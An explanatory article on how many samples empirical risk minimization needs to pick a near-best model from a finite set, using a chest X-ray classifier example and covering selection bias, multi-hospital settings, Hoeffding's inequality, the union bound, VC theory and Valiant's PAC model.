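# How many samples are needed to choose a predictor from a finite set of models, with one or several training environments

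## The problem: picking one model from many on limited data

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses, from a set of candidate models, the one with the smallest average error on a sample of data. For a finite set of candidates, statistical learning theory gives an explicit number for how large the sample must be for this choice to be nearly the best one available. That number grows with the number of candidates and with the range of the error on a single prediction. It also changes when the data come from several sources that differ from one another, such as hospitals or countries.

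The subject grew out of inequalities from the 1950s and 1960s on how far an average can differ from its expected value. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the Soviet Union, and later Leslie Valiant in the United States, built general theories of learning around the same question. Researchers have studied the case of several data sources mostly since the late 2010s, because models often do worse on data from sources they were not trained on.

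### A thousand classifiers for chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers have 1,000 candidate classifiers, which differ in network design, training settings or when training stopped. They test all 1,000 on a sample of X-rays that were not used to build them and whose correct diagnoses are known, then keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. Smaller versions of this procedure are routine. For example, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs for up to 50 passes over each of four X-ray collections, and each time kept the saved version with the lowest loss on validation images.

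The set of candidates is the hypothesis class, H, and |H| is the number of models in it. The engineers must fix H before they see the sample; otherwise they could add a classifier that has simply memorized the answers. H must also be finite. *PAC learning + uniform convergence* (2022), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, points out that this is true of every class of models on a real computer. A network that fills 100 megabytes, for example, is one of at most 2^838,860,800 possible files. Finiteness alone therefore guarantees little, and the size of H matters.

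The loss is a score for one prediction, here 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Its range, B, is the width of the interval in which the loss always lies, so B = 1 here. If a hospital counted a missed pneumonia as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the losses would lie between 0 and 10, and B would be 10.

A classifier's risk is its expected loss on a fresh X-ray from the data distribution. With this loss, the risk is the classifier's error rate over all the patients it could meet. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all those patients. The engineers can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n images in their sample. Kandasamy, Thampakkul and Pence (2024), in *PAC Learning and ERM*, describe this as treating the sample as if it were the whole distribution, with equal weight on every data point. ERM picks the candidate whose empirical risk is lowest.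 (Other authors write "true loss" or "population risk" for the risk, and "training loss" for the empirical risk.)

For the sample to be a fair guide, its images should be independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every image comes from the same distribution as those of the patients the software will later be used on. Independent means that one image gives no information about the next. Real collections can easily violate independence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 X-rays from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but these came from only 30,805 patients, and X-rays of the same lungs are not independent. The researchers therefore kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data.

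Two more numbers define success. The first is the accuracy, ε, which is the largest amount by which the chosen model's risk may exceed the best risk in H. If the best of the 1,000 classifiers errs on 15% of patients and ε = 0.1, the engineers accept any classifier that errs on at most 25%. Because ε is relative to the best candidate, an accepted classifier can still be poor. If the best one errs on 40% of patients, the engineers accept one that errs on 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

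The failure probability, δ, is the largest tolerated chance of drawing a sample that leads the engineers to choose a worse model than ε allows. With δ = 0.05, they succeed with probability at least 95%. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which the guarantee holds with the given ε and δ for every data distribution. The running example uses |H| = 1,000, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 throughout.

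A guarantee can hold only with high probability, because any finite sample can be misleading by chance. Zech and colleagues also had X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 34.2% of those carried a pneumonia label. A program that calls every image healthy would have a risk of 0.342 there. But ten images drawn at random include no pneumonia about 1.5% of the time, and on such a sample the program makes no mistakes. With 100 images the chance of this falls below one in 10^18, but no finite sample brings it to zero.

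The tolerance ε is needed for a similar reason. Two classifiers with risks of 0.150 and 0.151 differ by one mistake per thousand patients on average. A few hundred images are too few to tell reliably which is better, but picking the worse one does little harm. Theorists call a learner that meets both tolerances "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

### Why the winner looks better than it is

If the engineers had a single classifier, fixed in advance, its empirical risk would be right on average: too low on some samples, too high on others. The winner of a contest among 1,000 is different. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech, explains this with coins. Toss a fair coin ten times and the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, about 0.1%. Toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, and the chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is

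1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.624.

The chance that at least one coin shows nine heads or more is 99.998%.

Each coin now stands for a classifier that is right half the time, each toss for an X-ray, and heads for a correct diagnosis. Every classifier has a risk of 0.5, but the chosen one's empirical risk is almost certainly 0 or 0.1, and averages about 0.04. This happens even with a fair sample, because the engineers kept the lowest of 1,000 noisy scores, and that score tends to belong to a classifier that did well by chance.

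This downward bias does not depend on coins. Write R(h) for the risk of a model h, R̂(h) for its empirical risk, ĥ for the winner and E for the average over all possible samples. Then

E[R̂(ĥ)] = E[min R̂(h)] ≤ min R(h) ≤ E[R(ĥ)],

where each minimum runs over the models in H. The left-hand inequality holds because the minimum of many scores can never exceed the score of the truly best model, which is right on average. The right-hand one holds because the winner cannot be better than the best. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech accordingly give two possible reasons for the winner's low empirical risk: its risk may really be low, or it may have been lucky. Which is more likely depends on how many candidates there are.

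With 1,000 identical coins, the bias distorts only the score, because every choice is equally good. When the candidates differ, it can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose one coin is replaced with a classifier that can read X-rays, with a risk of 0.2, and the other 999 stay the same. On ten images, the good classifier makes no mistakes about 11% of the time, while at least one coin makes none 62% of the time. If the engineers break ties at random, they pick the good classifier in only about 8% of samples. With 100 images, they pick it more than 99% of the time.

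More data also shrinks the bias. The best of 1,000 fair coins shows about 66 heads in 100 tosses and about 551 in 1,000, so the winner's empirical risk rises from 0.04 to 0.34 and then to 0.45, toward the true 0.5. Adding candidates increases the bias only slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result for the expected size of the luckiest of several independent, normally distributed errors. It is 1.03 standard deviations with 4 candidates, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000. Real candidates also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so choosing among 1,000 near-copies of one network produces less bias than choosing among 1,000 separate coins.

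Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score on those items exceeded the accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Part of the excess comes from reusing the same items every round, which is a harder situation than choosing once from a fixed list.

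Public rankings can have the same bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 model. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would have been too high.

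Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and the current instruction on 64 items not used in the selection removes the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Scoring on fresh data does not improve the choice itself, however. To choose safely, the original sample must be large enough that a bad candidate is unlikely to score better than a good one by chance. The usual way to ensure this is to make the empirical risk close to the risk for every model in H at once, and the n this requires grows only with the logarithm of |H|.

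### Several hospitals, and three different goals

All of this assumes that the software will be used on the same kind of patients and images as those in the sample. A hospital that buys the software from elsewhere can't be sure of this. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on an X-ray system for hospitals in Thailand, lists the usual differences between institutions: imaging hardware and protocols, how common each disease is, and how people label the images.

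An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, in this case one hospital. Let k be the number of training environments and n still be the total number of examples across them. Each classifier now has k risks, one per hospital, so "the best classifier" can mean at least three things.

The engineers may want a low mixture risk, which is the average risk over the k hospitals, weighted by how many patients each one has. If they pool the images in these proportions and apply ERM, the pooled sample behaves like a sample from a single distribution, so the number of images they need doesn't depend on k.

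They may instead want a low risk at each of the k hospitals, which means a low worst-environment risk (the largest of the k risks). *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of hospitals with different patient populations that all deploy one common classifier. Suppose there are three hospitals of equal size. A classifier with risks of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35 has an average risk of 0.15, which is lower than that of a classifier with a risk of 0.18 at every hospital, but its worst-environment risk is much higher. An average risk of r over k equally weighted hospitals is compatible with a risk of up to k times r at one of them. Even the best single model may have a much higher worst-case error than a separate model for each hospital would, so *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) describes the standard benchmark as the lowest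 worst-case error that a single model can reach across all the distributions.

Or they may want a low risk at a hospital that supplied no data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this goal domain generalization and distinguish it from doing well on every known group. Their *WILDS* collection has ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions. One contains tumor images from five hospitals, with some hospitals used for training and a different one for testing.

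A study by Zech and colleagues shows how much performance on these goals can differ. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and measured it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On new images from the two hospitals combined, its AUC was 0.931. It was 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 at the NIH alone, and 0.815 at a group of Indiana hospitals that had supplied no training data. The risk on a mixture is an average of the risks at the two hospitals, so it cannot be better than both. An AUC can, because it also rewards ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. Pneumonia labels were common at Mount Sinai and rare at the NIH (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize the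 hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

They then tested this explanation with training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana, the new hospital. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixture but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

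A change in the order of the candidates is more worrying for anyone choosing among them. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on images from a Boston hospital. The network with the highest AUC on new images from Boston (0.893) had the lowest on images from the NIH (0.475, slightly worse than guessing), and the one with the lowest AUC in Boston (0.760) had the highest at the NIH (0.741). This reversal did not occur everywhere, and on images from a Spanish hospital a third network came first. But a larger Boston sample would only have made an engineer more certain to pick the network that did worst at the NIH.

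Studies disagree about how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. Rafferty and Rajan's networks fell from AUCs of about 0.9 at the NIH to about 0.5 on Stanford images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also moved networks from NIH to Stanford images, and the AUC of one network fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The same network's AUC rose at two hospitals in Hanoi. The two studies covered different sets of findings and prepared their images differently. Chapagai and colleagues also tested against the consensus of several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

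A model can keep its ranking ability in a new setting and still have a very different risk, because a loss that counts wrong diagnoses depends on the cut-off above which the model reports disease. Chapagai and colleagues tuned the network's cut-offs at the NIH and kept them at Stanford. The share of patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) that the network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still ranked those patients well.

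In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) formalize the new-hospital goal as finding the model whose largest risk over all environments, including those without training data, is as small as possible. No number of X-rays from the k known hospitals is enough for this unless the new hospital is related to the old ones in some way. One option is to assume that hospitals are random draws from a larger population, in which case both k and n need to be large. Another is to assume that some features of the image predict the disease in the same way everywhere, which is the idea behind invariant risk minimization.

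## 1963 to 1974: one inequality for one model, then for all models at once

All three goals build on a simpler case, in which the sample and the future patients come from the same distribution. The number of images needed then depends on how far a model's empirical risk can lie from its risk. Take a single classifier that the engineers fix before they draw the sample. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, each with expected value R(h). An inequality by the nineteenth-century Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev applies to any such average:

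P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ t) ≤ V/(nt²).

Here P is probability, t is any distance, and V is the variance of a single loss, meaning its expected squared distance from its mean. For a loss of 0 or 1, V is at most 1/4, so the right-hand side is at most 1/(4nt²) for every distribution. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, call this form the most standard route to the law of large numbers.

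Setting 1/(4nt²) equal to δ gives n = 1/(4δt²). With δ = 0.05 and t = 0.05 (half the accuracy in the running example, for a reason given below), one classifier needs 2,000 images. The weakness of this bound is that n grows in proportion to 1/δ, so a failure probability 100 times smaller requires 100 times as many images, or 200,000. To keep the total failure probability for 1,000 classifiers at 0.05, engineers can allow each classifier only 0.00005, which requires 2 million images. Bloch (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Learnability*, does this calculation with a rougher bound on the variance and calls the result pessimistic, because the sample must contain more examples than there are models.

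### Hoeffding's inequality

Averages of bounded quantities stay much closer to their expected value than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. For 2,000 tosses of a fair coin, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance that the share of heads differs from 50% by 5 or more percentage points. The true chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, first published in 1963, gives a bound that falls exponentially with n. The proof starts from a simple fact, Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative, and has mean m, reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. (If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the mean above m.) Let Y be the loss on one image minus R(h), so that Y has mean zero and lies in an interval of width B. The average of n such values is at least t exactly when their sum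 is at least nt. For any λ > 0, this is the same as e^(λ × sum) being at least e^(λnt). Markov's inequality then gives

P(R̂(h) − R(h) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E[e^(λY)])^n.

The power n appears because the losses are independent. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Chebyshev's inequality comes from the same argument with a square in place of the exponential.

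The statistician Herman Chernoff had already used this device in 1952 to compare tests that add up independent observations and reject a hypothesis when the sum passes a threshold. He chose the λ that makes the bound smallest and showed that the resulting bound falls at the correct exponential rate as n grows. But calculating this bound requires E[e^(λY)], which depends on the whole distribution of the losses, which the engineers do not know. Hoeffding found a bound that requires only the ends of the interval.

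The key step is now called Hoeffding's lemma:

E[e^(λY)] ≤ e^(λ²B²/8).

The proof bounds ψ(λ), the logarithm of the left-hand side. At λ = 0, ψ is zero, and its slope is the mean of Y, which is also zero. Its second derivative at any λ is the variance Y would have if the probability of each value y were multiplied by e^(λy) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The reweighted Y still lies in an interval of width B, so it is never more than B/2 from the midpoint, and its variance is at most B²/4. Integrating this bound twice from λ = 0 gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²B²/8.

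With the lemma, the exponent in the bound becomes n(λ²B²/8 − λt). It is lowest at λ = 4t/B², where it equals −2nt²/B². The same argument applied to −Y covers errors in the other direction. Adding the two gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/B²).

A single classifier now needs 738 images instead of 2,000 for t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The reduction is greater when the failure probability δ is smaller. At δ = 0.0005, the number rises only to 1,659, while Chebyshev's inequality requires 200,000.

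### Why the chosen model needs more

Both inequalities hold for a model fixed in advance. In the 1960s some Soviet researchers also applied such bounds to a model chosen on the same data. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) describes an example from a paper by Yakov Khurgin and his student Loginov, which Chervonenkis and Vapnik reviewed in the summer of 1965. Khurgin and Loginov had used Chebyshev's inequality to conclude that about 300 observations bring a learner within 10% of the best possible result, and about 10,000 within 1%, whatever the set of decision rules (models). Khurgin reasoned that the bound is true for any rule, therefore for all rules, and therefore for the chosen one.

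Chervonenkis replied that a person met at random in Moscow might have syphilis with probability one in 100,000, but that the probability is much higher for a person met at a Moscow venereal clinic. He compared looking for the best rule to visiting the clinic.

A small share of possible samples is misleading about any one model, and Hoeffding's inequality limits that share. But different models have different misleading samples, so with enough models, almost every sample is misleading about at least one of them, and ERM tends to pick such a model. In Abu-Mostafa's coin example, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one fixed classifier gets ten out of ten diagnoses right to 0.7%, but the best of 1,000 classifiers gets all ten right 62% of the time.

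The proof fails for the winner because it assumes that the losses of h on the sample have expected value R(h). The winner's losses on the sample are lower than that on average, because of the selection bias described earlier.

### The union bound and the comparison with the best model

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had begun working on the problem in autumn 1962, without using probability. They hoped that a teacher who knew which of N rules was right could single it out with about log N well-chosen examples, but this fails in a simple case. Suppose 999 rules each label only one image as pneumonia, a different image for each rule, and a thousandth rule labels every image healthy. If the thousandth rule is right, each example eliminates at most one other rule, so the teacher needs 999 examples.

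In March 1963 they changed the question so that the examples were random and the learner could choose any rule close enough to the right one. Choosing one of the 999 other rules then does little harm, because a rule that is wrong about one rare image is nearly right. A sample size that grows with the logarithm of N was enough.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first published theorem, in 1964, covered only rules that make no mistakes on the sample, a case in which fewer examples suffice. Gammerman and Vovk call the N in the formula a real breakthrough, because colleagues saw no need for such a correction. According to *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015), others objected that the result was too special because it needed a finite set of rules and allowed no training errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed both restrictions in 1966 and 1967, and they collected the results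 in their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*.

For a finite set of models that do make mistakes, Vapnik (2006), in *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Pattern Recognition*, combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Let each event be that one model's empirical risk is more than t away from its risk. Then

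P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nt²/B²).

The models can depend on one another in any way. This matters because the engineers test all of them on the same images, so a sample with many difficult cases raises every model's empirical risk.

When the event does not happen, every empirical risk is within t of the corresponding risk. This is uniform convergence, and it covers the winner too, because the winner is one of the models in H. Write h* for the model with the lowest risk, and let t = ε/2. Three comparisons then link it to the winner, ĥ:

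R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The first inequality is uniform convergence applied to the winner. The second holds because ERM picked the lowest empirical risk, so h* cannot have a lower one. The third is uniform convergence applied to h*. If the best classifier, h*, errs on 15% of patients and ε = 0.1, it errs on at most 20% of the sample. The winner then also errs on at most 20% of the sample, and therefore on at most 25% of patients. Each use of uniform convergence can add t to the error, and the argument uses it twice, so t had to be ε/2 = 0.05.

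It remains to make the failure probability at most δ. Solving 2|H| exp(−nε²/(2B²)) ≤ δ for n gives the basic formula:

n ≥ (2B²/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 models, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × ln(40,000) ≈ 2,119.3, so 2,120 images are enough. Chebyshev's inequality with the same union bound required 2 million.

Uniform convergence also lets the engineers report a score from the same sample they used to choose the model. If the chosen model errs on 12% of the 2,120 images, its risk is between 7% and 17%, and this interval already accounts for choosing among 1,000 candidates. Fresh data would give a narrower interval, but this one requires no more images.

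### How the sample size responds

| Change to the running example | Images needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 2,120 |
| Twice as many models (2,000) | 2,258 |
| Half the failure probability (0.025) | 2,258 |
| Half the accuracy tolerance (0.05) | 8,478 |
| Twice the range of the loss (2) | 8,478 |

Doubling the number of models always adds 200 × ln 2, or about 139, images. Halving δ adds the same number, because |H| and δ enter the formula only as the ratio |H|/δ. With a million models, 3,501 images are enough. Greater precision requires many more images, since halving ε quadruples the sample.

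Doubling B with ε fixed also multiplies the required number of images by four, but this partly depends on the unit of measurement, since B and ε affect the number only through the ratio B/ε. For the earlier loss between 0 and 10, keeping ε at 0.1 takes 211,933 images, but 0.1 is then a hundredth of the range instead of a tenth. With ε = 1, the number is 2,120 again.

Often the sample is fixed and the engineers can only choose how many models to try. Solving the formula for ε gives

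ε = B √(2 ln(2|H|/δ)/n).

With 2,120 images, going from 1,000 to 2,000 classifiers raises ε from 0.100 to 0.103. The guarantee therefore improves if the best new classifier's error rate on patients is at least 0.4 percentage points lower than that of the best old one. According to Bloch, as H grows and n stays the same, the lowest risk in H and the winner's empirical risk usually fall, while the winner's actual risk falls and then rises.

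### The 2 in the logarithm, and other constants in print

The 2 in ln(2|H|/δ) comes from guarding against both overestimates and underestimates of every model's error. ERM needs only one of these guards per model, because it picks a bad model only if that model's error is underestimated or the error of h* is overestimated.

A direct comparison uses this. A model is bad if its risk exceeds R(h*) by more than ε. For each image, the loss of h* minus the bad model's loss lies between −B and B, an interval of width 2B, and has an expected value below −ε. ERM can choose the bad model over h* only if the average difference on the sample is zero or more, and so exceeds its expected value by more than ε. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−2nε²/(2B)²) = exp(−nε²/(2B²)).

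The exponent is the same as before, since the interval is twice as wide but the allowed error is also twice as large. There are at most |H| − 1 bad models and one event for each, so

n ≥ (2B²/ε²) ln(|H|/δ)

is enough. In the running example this is 1,981 images, a saving of 139. Engineers who use this version save 7% of the sample but give up the interval for the winner's risk.

The formula can still give a sample size well above what a particular problem needs. In the earlier example with one good classifier (risk 0.2) and 999 coins, 100 images were enough to pick the good one more than 99% of the time. For ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the direct comparison requires 256, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution of losses with a given range. Bounds that use the variance can require fewer images when two models usually agree, because most of the differences between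 their losses are then zero.

Printed versions of the formula differ by factors of four, mostly because ε bounds different quantities. Krishnamurthy's *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs* (2017) gives (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) for a loss of 0 or 1, and lecture notes by Lampert at IST Austria give the equivalent (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)). Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has 1/(2ε²) in front of the logarithm, which gives 530 images in the running example. But that theorem only guarantees that each predictor's empirical risk is within ε of its risk. By the three comparisons, the risk of the chosen predictor is then within 2ε of the best, which is 0.2 in the example. Replacing ε with ε/2 reduces that gap to ε and gives 2,120 images again.

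Ahuja and colleagues, who analyze several training environments, give (8L²/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) for ERM, where n is the total number of examples from all environments. L is a limit on the absolute value of the loss, so the loss can lie anywhere between −L and L. That interval has width B = 2L, so 2B² = 8L² and the formula is the same. However, the two losses they study, squared error and cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities), are never negative. They lie between 0 and L, so B = L and 2L² is enough. With L = 1, the published formula gives 8,478 images for the running example, four times the number obtained with 2L².

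### Near-copies, covers and infinite classes

The more the models' misleading samples overlap, the more the union bound overstates the chance that at least one model is misled. Suppose each of the 1,000 classifiers has a 0.00005 chance of a misleading sample. If they make their mistakes independently, the exact chance that at least one is misled is 4.88%, close to the union bound's 5%. If all 1,000 are copies of one network, the chance is 0.005%, and the union bound overstates it by a factor of 1,000.

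Hoeffding's inequality itself also makes the required sample somewhat larger than necessary. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that nobody improved the 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors. For a model with risk near 0.5 and a sample of 2,120, the bound is about 12 times the true probability. Using the true probability would reduce the sample to about 1,650, so even a large overestimate of the probability adds only a moderate number of images.

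Real candidates are usually somewhere between copies and independent models. Suppose the 1,000 classifiers are versions saved during ten training runs, 100 from each, and every version has a risk within 0.01 of the final version from its run. The engineers can test only the ten final versions. They give up at most 0.01 by ignoring the others, which leaves 0.09 of the tolerance for sampling error, and

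(2/0.09²) × ln(20/0.05) ≈ 1,479.4,

so 1,480 images are enough instead of 2,120. They do not need diagnosed X-rays to check that the versions are close. The risks of two classifiers cannot differ by more than the share of images on which they disagree, and the engineers can estimate that share from images without labels.

A cover, or ε-net, is a small set of representatives such that every model in H is close to one of them. Vapnik shows that the logarithm of the number of representatives can replace ln|H| if we add a term for the distance between a model and its representative. This also works for infinite classes that have a finite cover. A finer cover makes the extra term smaller but needs more representatives.

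Vapnik and Chervonenkis's critics cared about infinite classes. Chervonenkis recalled that the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin refused to listen to talk of "some finite set of decision rules". In July 1966, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to count models in an infinite class. They compared the empirical risk with that on a second, imaginary sample of n examples instead of with the unknown risk. This comparison involves only 2n examples, so models that give the same labels to all of them count as one. Let m(r) be the largest number of different labelings that the class can produce on r points. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved that, for n ≥ 2/t², the chance that at least one model's empirical risk differs from its risk by more than t is at most 4m(2n) exp(−nt²/8). They also proved that m(r) either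 equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a power of r. The largest r with m(r) = 2^r is the VC dimension, d. If d is finite, a sharper version of this result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, shows that ln m(2n) is at most d ln(2en/d), where e ≈ 2.718. This takes the place of ln|H|.

The VC dimension is often close to the number of adjustable parameters. It is 1 for a single cut-off on a score and p + 1 for linear classifiers with p inputs. Zhao gives the exception of classifiers that report the sign of sin(ax). They have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Vapnik illustrates this with a program that stores the sample, repeats the stored answers and assigns everything else to one fixed category. Its empirical risk is always zero,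 but it usually learns nothing about new cases.

Gammerman and Vovk report that the mathematician Boris Gnedenko read the first announcement of these results and told Vapnik and Chervonenkis that their work was not statistics. The announcement appeared in 1968, two years after they first submitted it. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) describes it as the true beginning of statistical learning theory.

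The 1971 inequality covers infinitely many models, but it still requires many images. Suppose the engineers have one network and only need to choose the cut-off above which it reports pneumonia. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality requires about 51,000 images. If they store the cut-off as a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^64 possible models, and the finite formula requires only 9,611. The difference comes from the looser constants in the 1971 proof.

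Krishnamurthy suggests the same rounding for any model with real-valued parameters. Each 64-bit parameter then adds 64 × ln 2 to the logarithm, or about 8,900 images in the running example. That is practical for one cut-off but not for a large network chosen from all its possible settings. For the network mentioned earlier, one of 2^838,860,800 possible files, the formula gives about 116 billion images. The VC dimension does not solve this problem. Zhao notes that VC bounds for neural networks are useful only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and many networks that work well in practice have far more parameters than examples. The hospital avoids the problem because its engineers finished training before they drew the sample, so they are choosing among 1,000 fixed networks rather than all the settings each network could have.

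## 1984 to 1992: when one model is perfect, description length, and how many samples are unavoidable

The running example needs 2,120 images because even the best of the 1,000 classifiers may make many mistakes. If one of the classifiers makes none, 100 images are enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis covered this case in a 1964 theorem, but many computer scientists came to it through a model of learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984.

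### Valiant's model

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which rules a program can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. The rules are logical formulas over yes-or-no variables, such as "fever and a shadow on the lung, but no recent surgery". The program receives cases for which the right rule is true, drawn at random from a distribution it does not know. It may also be able to ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether the rule is true of a particular case.

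Valiant calls a class of rules learnable if the same algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a rule with risk at most ε for every right rule in the class and every distribution. Its running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of variables and the length of the right rule. (Valiant used one number to set both ε and δ, and did not allow the returned rule to be true where the right rule is false.)

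This limit on running time was new. Valiant found three classes of formulas that can be learned within it, and gave evidence from cryptography that the class of all small logical circuits cannot. An algorithm that could learn every such circuit could also work out an encryption function from examples of its output. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, because the logarithm of the number of small circuits is fairly small. For a list of 1,000 classifiers, computing time hardly matters. *The PAC learning model* (Zhang, 2019) drops the time limit and considers only how many examples are enough.

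### One perfect model

Suppose the loss is 0 or 1 and some model in H has a risk of zero. Then

n ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough for ERM to choose a model with risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To prove the theorem, call a model bad if its risk is above ε. A bad model is right about one random image with probability less than 1 − ε, and about all n independent images in the sample with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad model makes no mistakes on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εn), and the theorem's n makes this at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that makes no mistakes on the sample has risk at most ε. ERM picks such a model, because the perfect model makes no mistakes on the sample.

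In the running example, 10 × ln(20,000) ≈ 99.03, so 100 images are enough. The saving grows as ε shrinks:

| Accuracy, ε | Images if one classifier is perfect | Images in general |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,120 |
| 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |

The proof needs so few images because it only has to rule out bad models that make no errors on them. *The PAC Model* (Livni, 2021) remarks that the proof for the general case instead estimates the risk of every model, even those the learner never chooses. With 100 images and 1,000 classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee only that these estimates are within 0.23 of the true risks. A classifier with a risk of 0.3 might well err on 22 or 38 of the 100 images, but this does no harm when one model is perfect, because the learner would choose that classifier only if it erred on none. The chance of that is below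 one in 10^15.

The engineers need not know in advance that a perfect classifier exists. The argument about bad models holds for any distribution, so if the winner makes no mistakes on 100 images, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its risk is at most 0.1. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, adds that the learner can use any method to find a rule that fits the sample, as long as the rule belongs to the class fixed beforehand.

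In practice, a model rarely matches every label in the data. Livni gives labeling mistakes, unusual cases and a preference for simple or fast models as reasons to expect some errors. If 2% of recorded diagnoses are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will match the recorded diagnoses for all of 100 images only 13% of the time.

### Occam's razor

The theorem depends on H only through ln|H|, which is roughly the number of bits needed to name one of its members. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth used this to connect learning with short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) descriptions of at most ℓ bits. If a learner finds one of them that fits all n examples, its risk is therefore at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

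n ≥ ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

They showed that the learner doesn't have to find the shortest description. The description's length may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly than n to some power below 1. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, explains this as compression. The n diagnoses in a sample take up n bits, so a much shorter rule that reproduces them must capture a pattern in them. Vapnik's program that stores the sample also reproduces them, but doesn't compress them. For ε = 0.1, the formula allows only about 0.14 bits of description per image. A learner whose descriptions are at most 10√n bits long meets this condition once it has about 4,900 images.

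Suppose doctors record 1,000 yes-or-no findings for each patient, and a patient has the disease exactly when three particular findings have the right values. A rule of this type can require each finding to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^1000 rules, and the theorem requires 11,017 patients. About 1.3 billion of these rules use three findings or fewer, and a learner that considers only those needs 241 patients.

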